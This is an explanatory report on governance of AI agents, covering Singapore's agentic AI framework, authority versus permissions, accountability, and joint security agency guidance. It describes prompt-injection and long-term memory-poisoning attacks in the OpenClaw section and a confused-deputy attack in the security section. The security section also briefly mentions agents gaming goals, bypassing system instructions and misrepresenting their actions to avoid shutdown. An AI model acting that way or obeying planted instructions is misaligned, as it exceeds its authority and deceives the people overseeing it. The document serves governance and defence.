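# Governance requirements for agentic AI: unauthorised actions and accountability

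## AI agents, their permissions, and the parties who build and use them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. Companies use agents to write and run code, handle customer enquiries, change records and place orders. An agent's error can lead to a wrong payment or a deleted database. Governments and regulators have therefore begun to set out what the organisations that build and use agents must do, what counts as an agent acting without authority, and who is accountable for the result. Contract lawyers, security engineers and AI researchers had already worked on parts of this problem, but they don't use terms the same way, and "authority" has at least three meanings in the current literature.

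### What an agent consists of

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user-defined goal. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the definitions in eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks with the architectures of six leading developers. He found that legal definitions consistently confuse a model's capabilities with the architecture of the agent around it. The scope of the term "agentic AI" also varies. The OECD article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves it for systems of several co-ordinated agents, while IMDA also applies it to single agents.

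Distinguishing an agent's parts helps avoid the confusion that Jego describes. In an agent that buys supplies, for example, a model, usually a large language model, interprets a request and produces a plan. Instructions in ordinary language give the agent a role and some limits, such as "order only from the approved list". Memory holds information from earlier sessions, such as last month's orders. Separate tools let the agent search a catalogue, write to the supplier database and submit an order. Protocols standardise how these systems communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol links agents to each other. IMDA also counts controls and logs among the core components. Access controls restrict what the agent can see or change, guardrails check its behaviour against policy, approval checkpoints make it wait for a person, and logs record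 what it did.

Like an agent, a chatbot has a model, instructions and often memory. But it lacks tools that change anything, so a person has to act on its output before it affects the world. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) gives the example of computer crime, where a chatbot does harm when somebody runs the malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly.

In practice, systems are agentic to different degrees. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four properties that make a system more agentic: underspecification (it can reach a goal without directions on how), directness of impact (its actions take effect with no human in between), goal-directedness, and long-term planning. The paper uses a literature review as an example. A user with a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and take the notes,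 whereas a more agentic system could do these steps itself if given the topic.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agentic architecture, for the purposes of its project, as one that takes instructions, gathers further context because of them, processes the results and potentially acts. This excludes language models that answer from training data alone and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model.

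### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal. The two vary separately, as IMDA illustrates with a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a specific one; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
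| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys new features unaided |

Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous yet affect only the product they are making. In the terms used here, these robots have a lot of autonomy but a very small action-space.

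A company narrows an agent's action-space by removing a tool or making a database read-only. It lowers the agent's autonomy by writing a detailed procedure or involving people more. IMDA describes four degrees of involvement: a person approves every action; a person and the agent work together, with approval at significant steps; the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures; or a person only observes and perhaps audits afterwards. The action-space is much harder to bound for computer-use agents, which scroll, click and type as a person would, because a single tool may let them do nearly everything a person could do at that machine.

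### Permission and authority

IMDA gives "authority" as another name for action-space. This is awkward when judging whether an agent overstepped, because it leaves no word for actions the agent could take but should not have taken. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use "authority" for four sets of rights: over data, inferences, tools and actions.

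An agent's permissions are the actions the technical system lets it take. Its authority is what the people entitled to decide have allowed it to do, which can be narrower than its permissions. An unauthorised action is one outside the agent's authority, whether or not the software allowed it. Frameworks differ on whose authority counts. Singapore's wording, for example, covers an agent that skips an approval required by company policy.

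Security engineers begin with identity. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, as IEEE's *Authorization* explains, determines what that party may do. A purchasing agent can prove its identity and still have no access to the payroll. The word "authorisation" can refer to either a software setting or a management decision. NIST's glossary entry *authorization* lists about a dozen definitions, including a right or permission to access a system resource and a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to accept the risk.

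An agent built on a general-purpose model may be able to do far more than it is authorised to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid request to a broker although its authority excludes placing orders. Telling the model to act as a research analyst steers its behaviour but creates no enforceable limit. Permission for one action also does not necessarily include permission for the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent with access to a document may lack authority to transmit it. The same paper distinguishes a grant, by which a user delegates part of their own authority to an agent for a task, from an approval, by which a person explicitly confirms a sensitive operation.

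It is hard to match an agent's permissions to its authority because people rarely state that authority in full. The request "Handle my travel", an example in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the traveller's identity documents. The paper proposes a layer of software that turns such requests into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and requirements for approval.

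The rule of least privilege says that an agent should have only the access its task needs, but someone still has to choose the limits. Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how to apply the rule when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will need to do. Tight permissions block legitimate work, but with broad ones the limits depend in practice on how the agent interprets its instructions.

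Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. The person who delegates, called the principal, can give the agent express authority, and implied authority, which is inferred from the circumstances, can fill the gaps. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews attempts to extend these rules to AI agents. One problem it reports, from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, is that it can be unclear what the principal conveyed and how much discretion the agent had.

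### The parties in the chain

Six kinds of party appear in IMDA's account of who builds and uses agents:

- The model developer trains the AI model and so sets its general capabilities and behaviour.
- The platform provider offers the software or cloud service on which others build and run agents.
- The system provider, or app developer, assembles a working agent from a model, instructions and tools.
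- The tool provider supplies what the agent connects to, such as a payment interface or an MCP server.
- The deployer puts the agent to work, whether it built the agent or bought it.
- The user gives the agent its goal and may supervise it.

These are roles, and one company can hold several of them. A firm that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, gives the example of a scheduling assistant. OpenAI develops the model and runs the infrastructure that connects it to tools. Another company writes the instructions and the interface, and a customer asks the assistant for a meeting. The paper classes OpenAI as the model developer and, jointly with the other company, as the "system deployer", a term it uses to cover both building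 and operating the system.

When an agent causes harm, several parties may have been able to prevent it. Shavit and colleagues' white paper describes a hypothetical case in which a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable; the system deployer could have required approval before any purchase; the user could have chosen not to let a system with known faults make purchases; and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they give no fixed formula for choosing which. They suggest that responsibility for a diagnostic agent may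 fall more on the user if the user is a hospital doctor, and more on the app developer if the product is a consumer app.

### From electronic agents to AI agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defined an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the terms. The official comment on section 9 attributes an electronic agent's actions to the person who uses it, on the reasoning that the program is a tool and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. The commissioners assumed that software stays within its programming, but they foresaw agents able "to act autonomously, and not just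 automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition. Proposals aimed at AI agents followed from 2023. Chan and colleagues wrote that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility away from people, and OpenAI's white paper proposed practices for the parties who build and use agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguished systems that act from those that only produce outputs or aid human decisions. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) returned to agency law, under which a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful conduct within its actual authority, and considered a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

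### Law, guidance and standards

Documents on AI agents differ in legal force. Binding law creates duties or legal consequences that a court or regulator can enforce. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act bound nobody when the uniform law commissioners approved it, and became law only as legislatures enacted it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* reproduces the act's rule on contracts between electronic agents. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act.

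IMDA's framework is voluntary guidance, so a company does not break the law by ignoring it. The framework is a "living document" of emerging best practices that the agency revises as companies send in comments and case studies.

Technical standards specify how systems should work or connect. OAuth, for example, specifies the tokens that give one program limited access to another, and OpenID Connect adds a standard way to convey identity. Booth and colleagues proposed to apply such standards to agents and produce a practice guide. The project is still collecting comments. Its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), now uses the term "SI agents" for AI agents, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

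Voluntary documents can still matter in court. Shavit and colleagues note that agreed best practices could become a foundation for the legal "standard of care", the conduct expected of a reasonable and prudent party.

### The purchasing agent

Take an invented case. A company has an AI agent that buys supplies. The agent may order from approved suppliers up to $5,000, and a manager must approve anything larger. Over some months it does the following:

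- (a) It splits one $9,800 purchase into two orders of $4,900.
- (b) It uses a stored administrator password to add a supplier.
- (c) It regularly ranks young, small suppliers lower.

Which of these are unauthorised actions, and who answers for them, depends on the rules one applies.

### What the evidence can show

Guidance and statutes are good evidence of what public bodies expect or require, but not of what companies do. A court decision shows how a rule applies to real facts, but it settles one dispute in one jurisdiction and may rest on grounds that have little to do with agents.

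Whether anyone can meet the requirements is an engineering question. A design paper can show that a control is possible and what assumptions it depends on, but not that it works in a large company. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the proposed frameworks for authenticated, auditable delegation as early research rather than widely validated infrastructure. Controlled tests go further, because researchers can count how often an agent breaks a rule and how often a safeguard catches it. The results apply only to the models, tasks and safeguards tested, and new models are released every few months.

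Incident reports come from real use and can reveal a chain of causes that no test designer thought of. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the runs without incidents and companies have reasons not to disclose the failures. Surveys cover many more organisations but rely on self-reporting. The OECD article cites survey data in which nearly half of respondents on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, used AI agents or planned to, and it cautions against treating adoption as a sign of maturity. It also calls for more empirical data on how organisations use agents and what effects this has.

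## Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It builds on a general AI framework from 2020 and is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they develop or buy them. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, said the framework was introduced because agents can access sensitive data, update databases and make payments, and because people tend to over-trust an automated system that has worked well before (automation bias). MDDI wanted guardrails that left room for innovation. IMDA, which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

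### Five harmful outcomes

IMDA lists five harmful outcomes that can follow when an agent malfunctions:

- Erroneous actions: the agent books an appointment on the wrong date or writes flawed code.
- Unauthorised actions: the agent acts "outside its permitted scope or authority".
- Biased or unfair actions: the agent's actions lead to unfair outcomes, especially between groups with different profiles and demographics.
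- Data breaches: the agent exposes or manipulates sensitive data, either because an attacker exploits it or because it fails to recognise the data as sensitive.
- Disruption to connected systems: the agent deletes a production codebase or overwhelms another system with requests.

The framework's example of an unauthorised action is an agent that acts without escalating the decision to a human for approval. In the January version, the duty to escalate came from a company policy or standard operating procedure. Version 1.5 adds explicit human instruction as a source. If an employee tells an agent to ask before it sends any email, an email sent without asking is now unauthorised even if the company has no policy on this. The software may well have allowed the email, so "authority" must mean something narrower here than it does where IMDA uses it to mean action-space.

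The examples of bias are in choosing vendors for procurement, disbursing grants, and hiring. Language models are known to produce biased output, and an agent can act on that output. It makes sense to list bias separately from unauthorised action, because an agent can rank suppliers as instructed, with the tools it was given, and still treat some unfairly. The categories can overlap. An agent that sends a customer's file to an outsider without the required approval has acted without authority and caused a data breach.

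Agents' speed makes all five risks harder to prevent, and IMDA points out that oversight mechanisms struggle to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Errors also spread from one step to the next. If an agent invents an inventory figure, later steps may reorder far too much stock. Further risks arise when several agents interact. A customer support agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks them, and pricing agents at different companies could settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude.

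### Assessing the risk and setting limits

IMDA's advice has four parts: assess and bound the risks, make humans accountable, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. Organisations should return to the earlier parts when monitoring finds a problem.

The assessment starts with whether the task suits an agent at all, since a fixed workflow sometimes does the job better. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is), and gives factors for each:

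| Factor | Bears on | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Both | Uses internal tools and sources | Sends data to third parties or reads the open web |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads data through a few set tools | Changes data or operates a whole computer |
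| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails outside parties |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | In-house agent, fully visible | Vendor's agent, with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that decide together or hand over work |

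External access appears under both headings because it can let data leak out and attacks come in. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. IMDA does not weight the factors or set a score above which an organisation should refuse to deploy. Each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so two companies with the same agent could reach opposite conclusions.

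Once an organisation accepts a use, it limits the agent's tools, its autonomy and the area it can affect. For example, a coding assistant with up-to-date documentation may not need web search, and an agent that runs code can do so in an isolated environment. IMDA prefers limits that work the same way every time. An access control that stops an agent from calling a tool is stronger than an instruction not to use it. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which supplied one of the case studies, by default keeps agents that come with bought software inside that software's ecosystem, because vendors may not have exhaustively tested what their agents do across platforms.

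### Identity and delegated access

Most identity systems assume a single individual with fixed permissions. IMDA explains that this assumption suits agents poorly, because one agent may act for several people with different permissions, or create sub-agents. While better standards are being developed, IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that other parties can verify cryptographically. It also recommends that a central system issue and track all identities, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove agents it no longer needs. Records should show in what capacity the agent acted, for instance independently or on behalf of a particular user.

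Each agent's identity should also be traceable to an accountable party: a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is odd because a supervising agent can't be held accountable. In that case, the agent can be traced to a person only if the supervising agent's own identity can be.

An agent's authorisations should be narrow, limited to a time or session, and non-transferable, with a defined way to request more. As a rule of thumb, a user should not be able to give an agent permissions beyond the user's own. The organisation should record each delegation of permissions.

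The rule of thumb, as worded, covers only the permissions that a user sets, but IMDA also accepts agents whose permissions come from their role instead. For example, a company-wide assistant may have access to every department's figures and take questions from someone entitled to see only one department's. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had a consultancy test its own system for this risk.

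### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The fullest example of risk assessment comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that builds agents for business software. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent, which took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

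| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, which the user confirms or rejects; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must sign off before anything runs |
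| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

For Tier 1, the agent records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly. Dayos reasons that errors in this tier do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. This is doubtful for access requests, since withdrawing access that the agent wrongly granted doesn't make somebody forget a file they have already read. The person who confirms the agent's proposal may also be the one who wanted the access. It is also unclear how an "access request" in Tier 1 differs from a change to permissions in Tier 3, which the agent is not allowed to handle.

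The sorting also depends on the agent, which reads each ticket and judges its urgency and complexity. If it mistakes a Tier 2 problem for a Tier 1 problem, no engineer sees the ticket before the agent acts. Dayos reports the money it saved but no error rate for any tier, so the example shows how to match oversight to risk but not how well this worked. Still, the method is concrete enough for another company to copy, and Dayos excluded the most dangerous tenth of the work. It plans to reconsider some Tier 3 actions once safeguards have proved effective in real environments.

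### Dividing responsibility

Under the framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA acknowledges that this is hard to apply when an agent's actions don't follow fixed logic and several parties contributed to the system. It therefore recommends assigning responsibilities in advance.

Inside the organisation, leaders set the goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and process for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and train users. Security teams set baseline protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

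This divides up the work but doesn't settle who is accountable when two teams each do part of it badly. If a product team leaves out an approval step and a user notices but says nothing, both have failed at a task on IMDA's list. PwC Singapore's arrangement for an agent that drafts reports comes closer to settling this. Its risk specialists advise on controls, its AI team builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists approve the drafts, but a named "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight.

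IMDA relies on contracts to divide responsibility between deployers and outside suppliers. The deployer should clarify each party's obligations, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and should reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. It should also ask the supplier to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and look for technical features such as a separate identity token for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the supplier can't provide these, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or keep the agent away from sensitive data. A small company buying from a large software vendor may have little power to negotiate these terms, so narrowing the agent's use is the option it controls most. A contract divides responsibility only between those who sign it, and IMDA doesn't say who should compensate a customer or a rejected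 supplier whom the agent has harmed.

### Approval, and checks on the people who approve

IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may trigger liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
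- Unusual behaviour, such as entering a system outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that a user has singled out, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A company that required approval for every message and payment would lose much of the benefit of having an agent, and IMDA says that continuous human oversight is impractical at scale. The list is therefore better read as a set of options for each organisation to choose from, depending on the amounts and people involved.

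Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. Tencent's coding assistant, for instance, explains complex commands in plain language before asking for approval. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, but a person reviewing an agent's plan may need to edit it. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification.

Approvers get tired and come to trust the agent too much, so IMDA wants organisations to audit them as well. It proposes measuring how often approvers reject or modify the agent's proposed actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that they are approving actions without properly reviewing them, and a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Organisations can also look for individual approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone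 else's.

A low override rate can result from either a careless approver or a very good agent. To tell which, the organisation has to independently check a sample of requests and estimate how many deserved rejection. IMDA gives no target values for either measurement. It says approvers need enough expertise to judge the action, and warns that the reasoning an agent displays may not accurately reflect why it acted.

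Automated monitoring supports the approvers by raising an alert when, for example, an agent repeatedly fails to call a tool. The system should refuse an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable or if the action is new and no approval policy covers it.

### Technical controls and information for users

For riskier actions, IMDA again favours fixed rules over instructions to the model, partly because different users write their instructions differently. If an agent must follow a procedure, building the sequence into the software is more robust than describing it in a prompt. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, enforces its payroll agent's limits in hardware. IMDA also sees a use for model-based safeguards, for example to detect harmful content, which takes too many forms for a fixed rule to cover.

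Before deployment, organisations should test whether the agent completes its task, follows policy (including asking for approval when it should), calls the right tools with the right permissions, and handles errors. An agent may behave differently on the same input, so they should repeat the tests and examine the whole workflow, not just the final output. Google and the Singapore government tested computer-use agents step by step in this way. IMDA has since published a starter kit for such tests. The kit, announced on 14 October, covers unauthorised actions, respect for permissions and whether safeguards work (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents took part in the consultation.

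Tests can't anticipate everything, so IMDA recommends a gradual rollout. GovTech, the government's technology agency, at first gave coding assistants only to its own staff, limited them to less critical systems, and didn't connect them to outside tools through MCP. After deployment, organisations should monitor the agent continuously, keep logs that nobody can delete, and decide beforehand which alerts pause the agent and which can wait for a scheduled review. They should also review changes such as a new model or a modified tool, since a small change in one agent can have large effects elsewhere.

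The last of the four parts concerns users. People who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, should be told that they are talking to an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data, and which human to contact if it malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, gives users factsheets that also state what its agents can't do, such as make hiring decisions. Employees who use agents in their work also need training to recognise common failures and to keep their skills. If agents take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff learn, a company may have nobody who can do the work when the agent is down.

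### OpenClaw

In May 2026 IMDA applied all four parts to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw began as a hobby project, came out in November 2025 and quickly gained many users. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that by late April a vulnerability database listed over 400 security flaws related to it, more than 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical.

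By default, OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, so it can open any file that user can open. This satisfies the rule of thumb that an agent should have no more access than its user, but it is still dangerous because few tasks need all of that access. An agent's access also needs to be limited to what its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. IMDA therefore advises people to run several agents with narrow roles, on a separate device or cloud instance, with accounts created for the purpose.

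Once someone connects OpenClaw to a Slack channel, it may accept instructions from any participant without further authentication. Attackers can also plant instructions in its long-term memory. In IMDA's example, an attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports and, separately, another to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks harmless, but an agent that follows both will send the company's data to an outsider the next time it writes a report.

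IMDA recommends that the system enforce approvals, because OpenClaw may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its prompt. The kill switch, the logging and the controls on outgoing traffic should be placed where the agent can't change them. Users should then test the controls by asking for something forbidden. For example, an agent told to "clean up the folder" should show a preview and wait for approval before it deletes anything.

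IMDA acknowledges that an assistant needs broad access and some autonomy to be helpful. It doesn't say how to balance helpfulness against risk, but it says people should accept the risk intentionally, not because they overlooked a default setting.

The OpenClaw study appears in shortened form in version 1.5, along with case studies from more than a dozen other organisations, including Dayos. The other additions are:

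- controls and logging as core components of an agent, and coverage of newer protocols, especially for commerce;
- the risks that arise when several agents interact;
- system complexity and the use of third-party products as risk factors;
- a distinction between platform providers and the system providers who build on them;
- override rates and response times as checks on approvers;
- the comparison of fixed rules with prompts, and the advice on managing changes;
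- more detail on the loss of skills and its effect on business continuity.

### When sources of authority conflict

Under Version 1.5, instructions, policies and procedures can all limit what an agent may do, but the framework doesn't rank them. Suppose company policy requires a manager's approval for any order above $5,000, and the manager tells the agent to stop asking for the rest of the week. If the agent then places an $8,000 order without asking, it follows the manager's instruction but breaches the policy. Under IMDA's definition, whether the order is authorised depends on whether the manager was entitled to waive the policy, and the framework has no rule for deciding that.

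Parts of the framework suggest how an agent should handle conflicting instructions. IMDA lets users set their own approval thresholds beyond the organisation's limits, which suggests that a user may add restrictions but not remove them. Similarly, under the rule of thumb on delegated permissions, nobody can delegate permissions they don't have. Together, these suggest that the stricter limit applies unless the person relaxing it has the power to do so, but this is an extrapolation. It also doesn't help when two people of equal standing give incompatible instructions, or when the customer support agent and the revenue protection agent each follow a legitimate policy of their own department. A company that wants its agents to handle such cases consistently has to write its own order of precedence.

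### Detecting and correcting bias

IMDA states that established principles, including fairness, still apply to agents but need translating into practice. The framework gives detailed guidance on agents' authority, covering identities, approvals and tests, but much less on fairness. Its recommended tests cover task completion, policy compliance, tool use and robustness, but none compares how an agent treats different groups. This may be partly because the framework builds on its 2020 predecessor and concentrates on what is new about agents.

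Some of the general measures could help against bias. X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps humans in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and trains them to notice when an agent misreads an unusual career path. But people who approve decisions one at a time can miss bias that shows only across many cases, as it often does. A manager who approves one ranking of suppliers may find nothing wrong with it, and the override rate will look normal. Someone would have to compare outcomes over months, and decide beforehand which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. IMDA offers no method or threshold for this.

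The framework also doesn't specify what to do once bias is found, such as whether to rerun past selections or tell the suppliers who lost out. The contact point for dissatisfied people is meant for the agent's users, but a rejected supplier may never have used the agent or known it existed.

Existing law fills part of the gap. MDDI (2025) told Parliament in October 2025 that broad legislation, including the Personal Data Protection Act and the Workplace Fairness Act, already covers many AI risks. In the same answer, reproduced in the Workers' Party's *Written answers to WP's oral questions and written questions* (2025), MDDI told organisations to monitor and mitigate risks such as algorithmic bias. The Workplace Fairness Act concerns employment, though, so it may protect a job applicant but not a small supplier.

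### Voluntary guidance under review

In May 2026 the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and how the government would ensure human accountability without explicit disclosure requirements. In its answer, MDDI (2026) described the framework as guidance. In a later reply, MDDI said that deployers "should" set up governance structures with designated oversight roles and adopt controls proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

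One argument for guidance is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Teo said in July that the errors and safety issues that arise from agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, 2026). IMDA rewrote much of its text within four months, which would be harder with a statute. But careless companies are probably the most likely to ignore voluntary advice, and a person harmed by their agents can't enforce it. The guidance may still have some effect. The trade publication MLex interpreted the OpenClaw study as a sign of what regulators will come to expect (*Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks*, 2026).

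The government has begun to consider stronger safeguards. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported Teo's position on 6 October, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health database. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Elysia Tan, 2026) reported that Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament the next day that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. MDDI had used almost the same words a year earlier.

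In November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity and mandate. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau supported the aim but would first work with industry and emerging standards before assessing whether such a registry was needed. Lau also said that agents can act on people's behalf but cannot be accountable in their place. GovTech is developing an internal registry of the agents that public agencies deploy and the officers responsible for them.

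## Guidance from security agencies and standards bodies

IMDA sorts the risks of agents by the resulting harm, while cybersecurity agencies focus more on how the harm comes about and so explain more about why an agent exceeds its authority. On 1 May 2026, six of these agencies, from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance is non-binding and is meant for governments, critical infrastructure and industry.

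The agencies say an agent is still an IT system, so they advise organisations to secure it within their existing cybersecurity framework instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. But they also warn that governance designed for human staff doesn't always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

### Five categories of risk

The first category is privilege, or the access an agent has. In the agencies' example, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which lets them change contracts and approve payments without setting off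 an alert. The audit log looks legitimate because everything happened under the agent's identity. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which somebody with few rights manipulates a trusted program that has many.

Design and configuration risks arise from how an organisation assembles the system. For example, a customer support agent might include a third-party scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. The system checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored result. If an attacker took over the component, the agent could still call account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker could then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the agents are poorly isolated from each other.

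To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. In another example, with no attacker, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. This is specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose.

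Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the example, a small flaw in co-ordination makes several agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent outputs that others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system.

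The last category, accountability, concerns what people can establish after agents have acted. For example, several agents might together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Because each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, the organisation can't tell which component or design choice caused the error. More logging only partly helps, because agents produce so much repetitive text that a reviewer may struggle to find what matters.

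### Attack, misconfiguration or the agent's own behaviour

The agencies have no separate category for an agent that exceeds its authority, and they use "unauthorised" without defining it. Their examples have different origins:

| Example | Category | What starts the trouble | What lets it succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Privilege | An attacker | Excessive permissions, checked once |
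| Customer support agent | Design and configuration | An attacker | Stale permission checks and weak separation |
| Patch agent | Behaviour | An insider's request | Permissions that ignore who is asking |
| Uptime agent | Behaviour | The agent's choice of method | A goal without clear limits |
| Agents that replan endlessly | Structural | A co-ordination flaw, then a bad tool | Agents that trust each other's output |
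| Agents that approve payments | Accountability | An error somewhere in the chain | Fragmented logs, which hide the cause |

In the first three examples, a malicious person exploits a mistake the organisation made in setting up the agent. The agencies thus treat unauthorised action mainly as an attack that misconfiguration makes possible. They also recognise that agents can overstep on their own. Besides the uptime agent, they mention agents that bypass system-level instructions to reach an objective and agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown.

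The patch agent fits awkwardly in the behaviour category, since it did what a person told it to do and its permissions allowed. The deletion was wrong because that person had no right to order it. The relevant authority here is the requester's, whereas IMDA's definition is based on the organisation's policies and instructions.

The distinction affects which safeguard works. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in the procurement and patch examples. They help less with the uptime agent, because an agent that manages servers may have good reasons to postpone an update. The organisation also has to limit the methods the agent may use, so the agencies ask for control flows that keep agents within "authorised objectives or actions". All six scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies give no figures on how often each kind of failure occurs.

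### What the agencies ask of each party

The agencies group their recommendations by stage. Those on design are mainly for developers, those on development for developers and vendors, and those on deployment and operation for vendors and operators.

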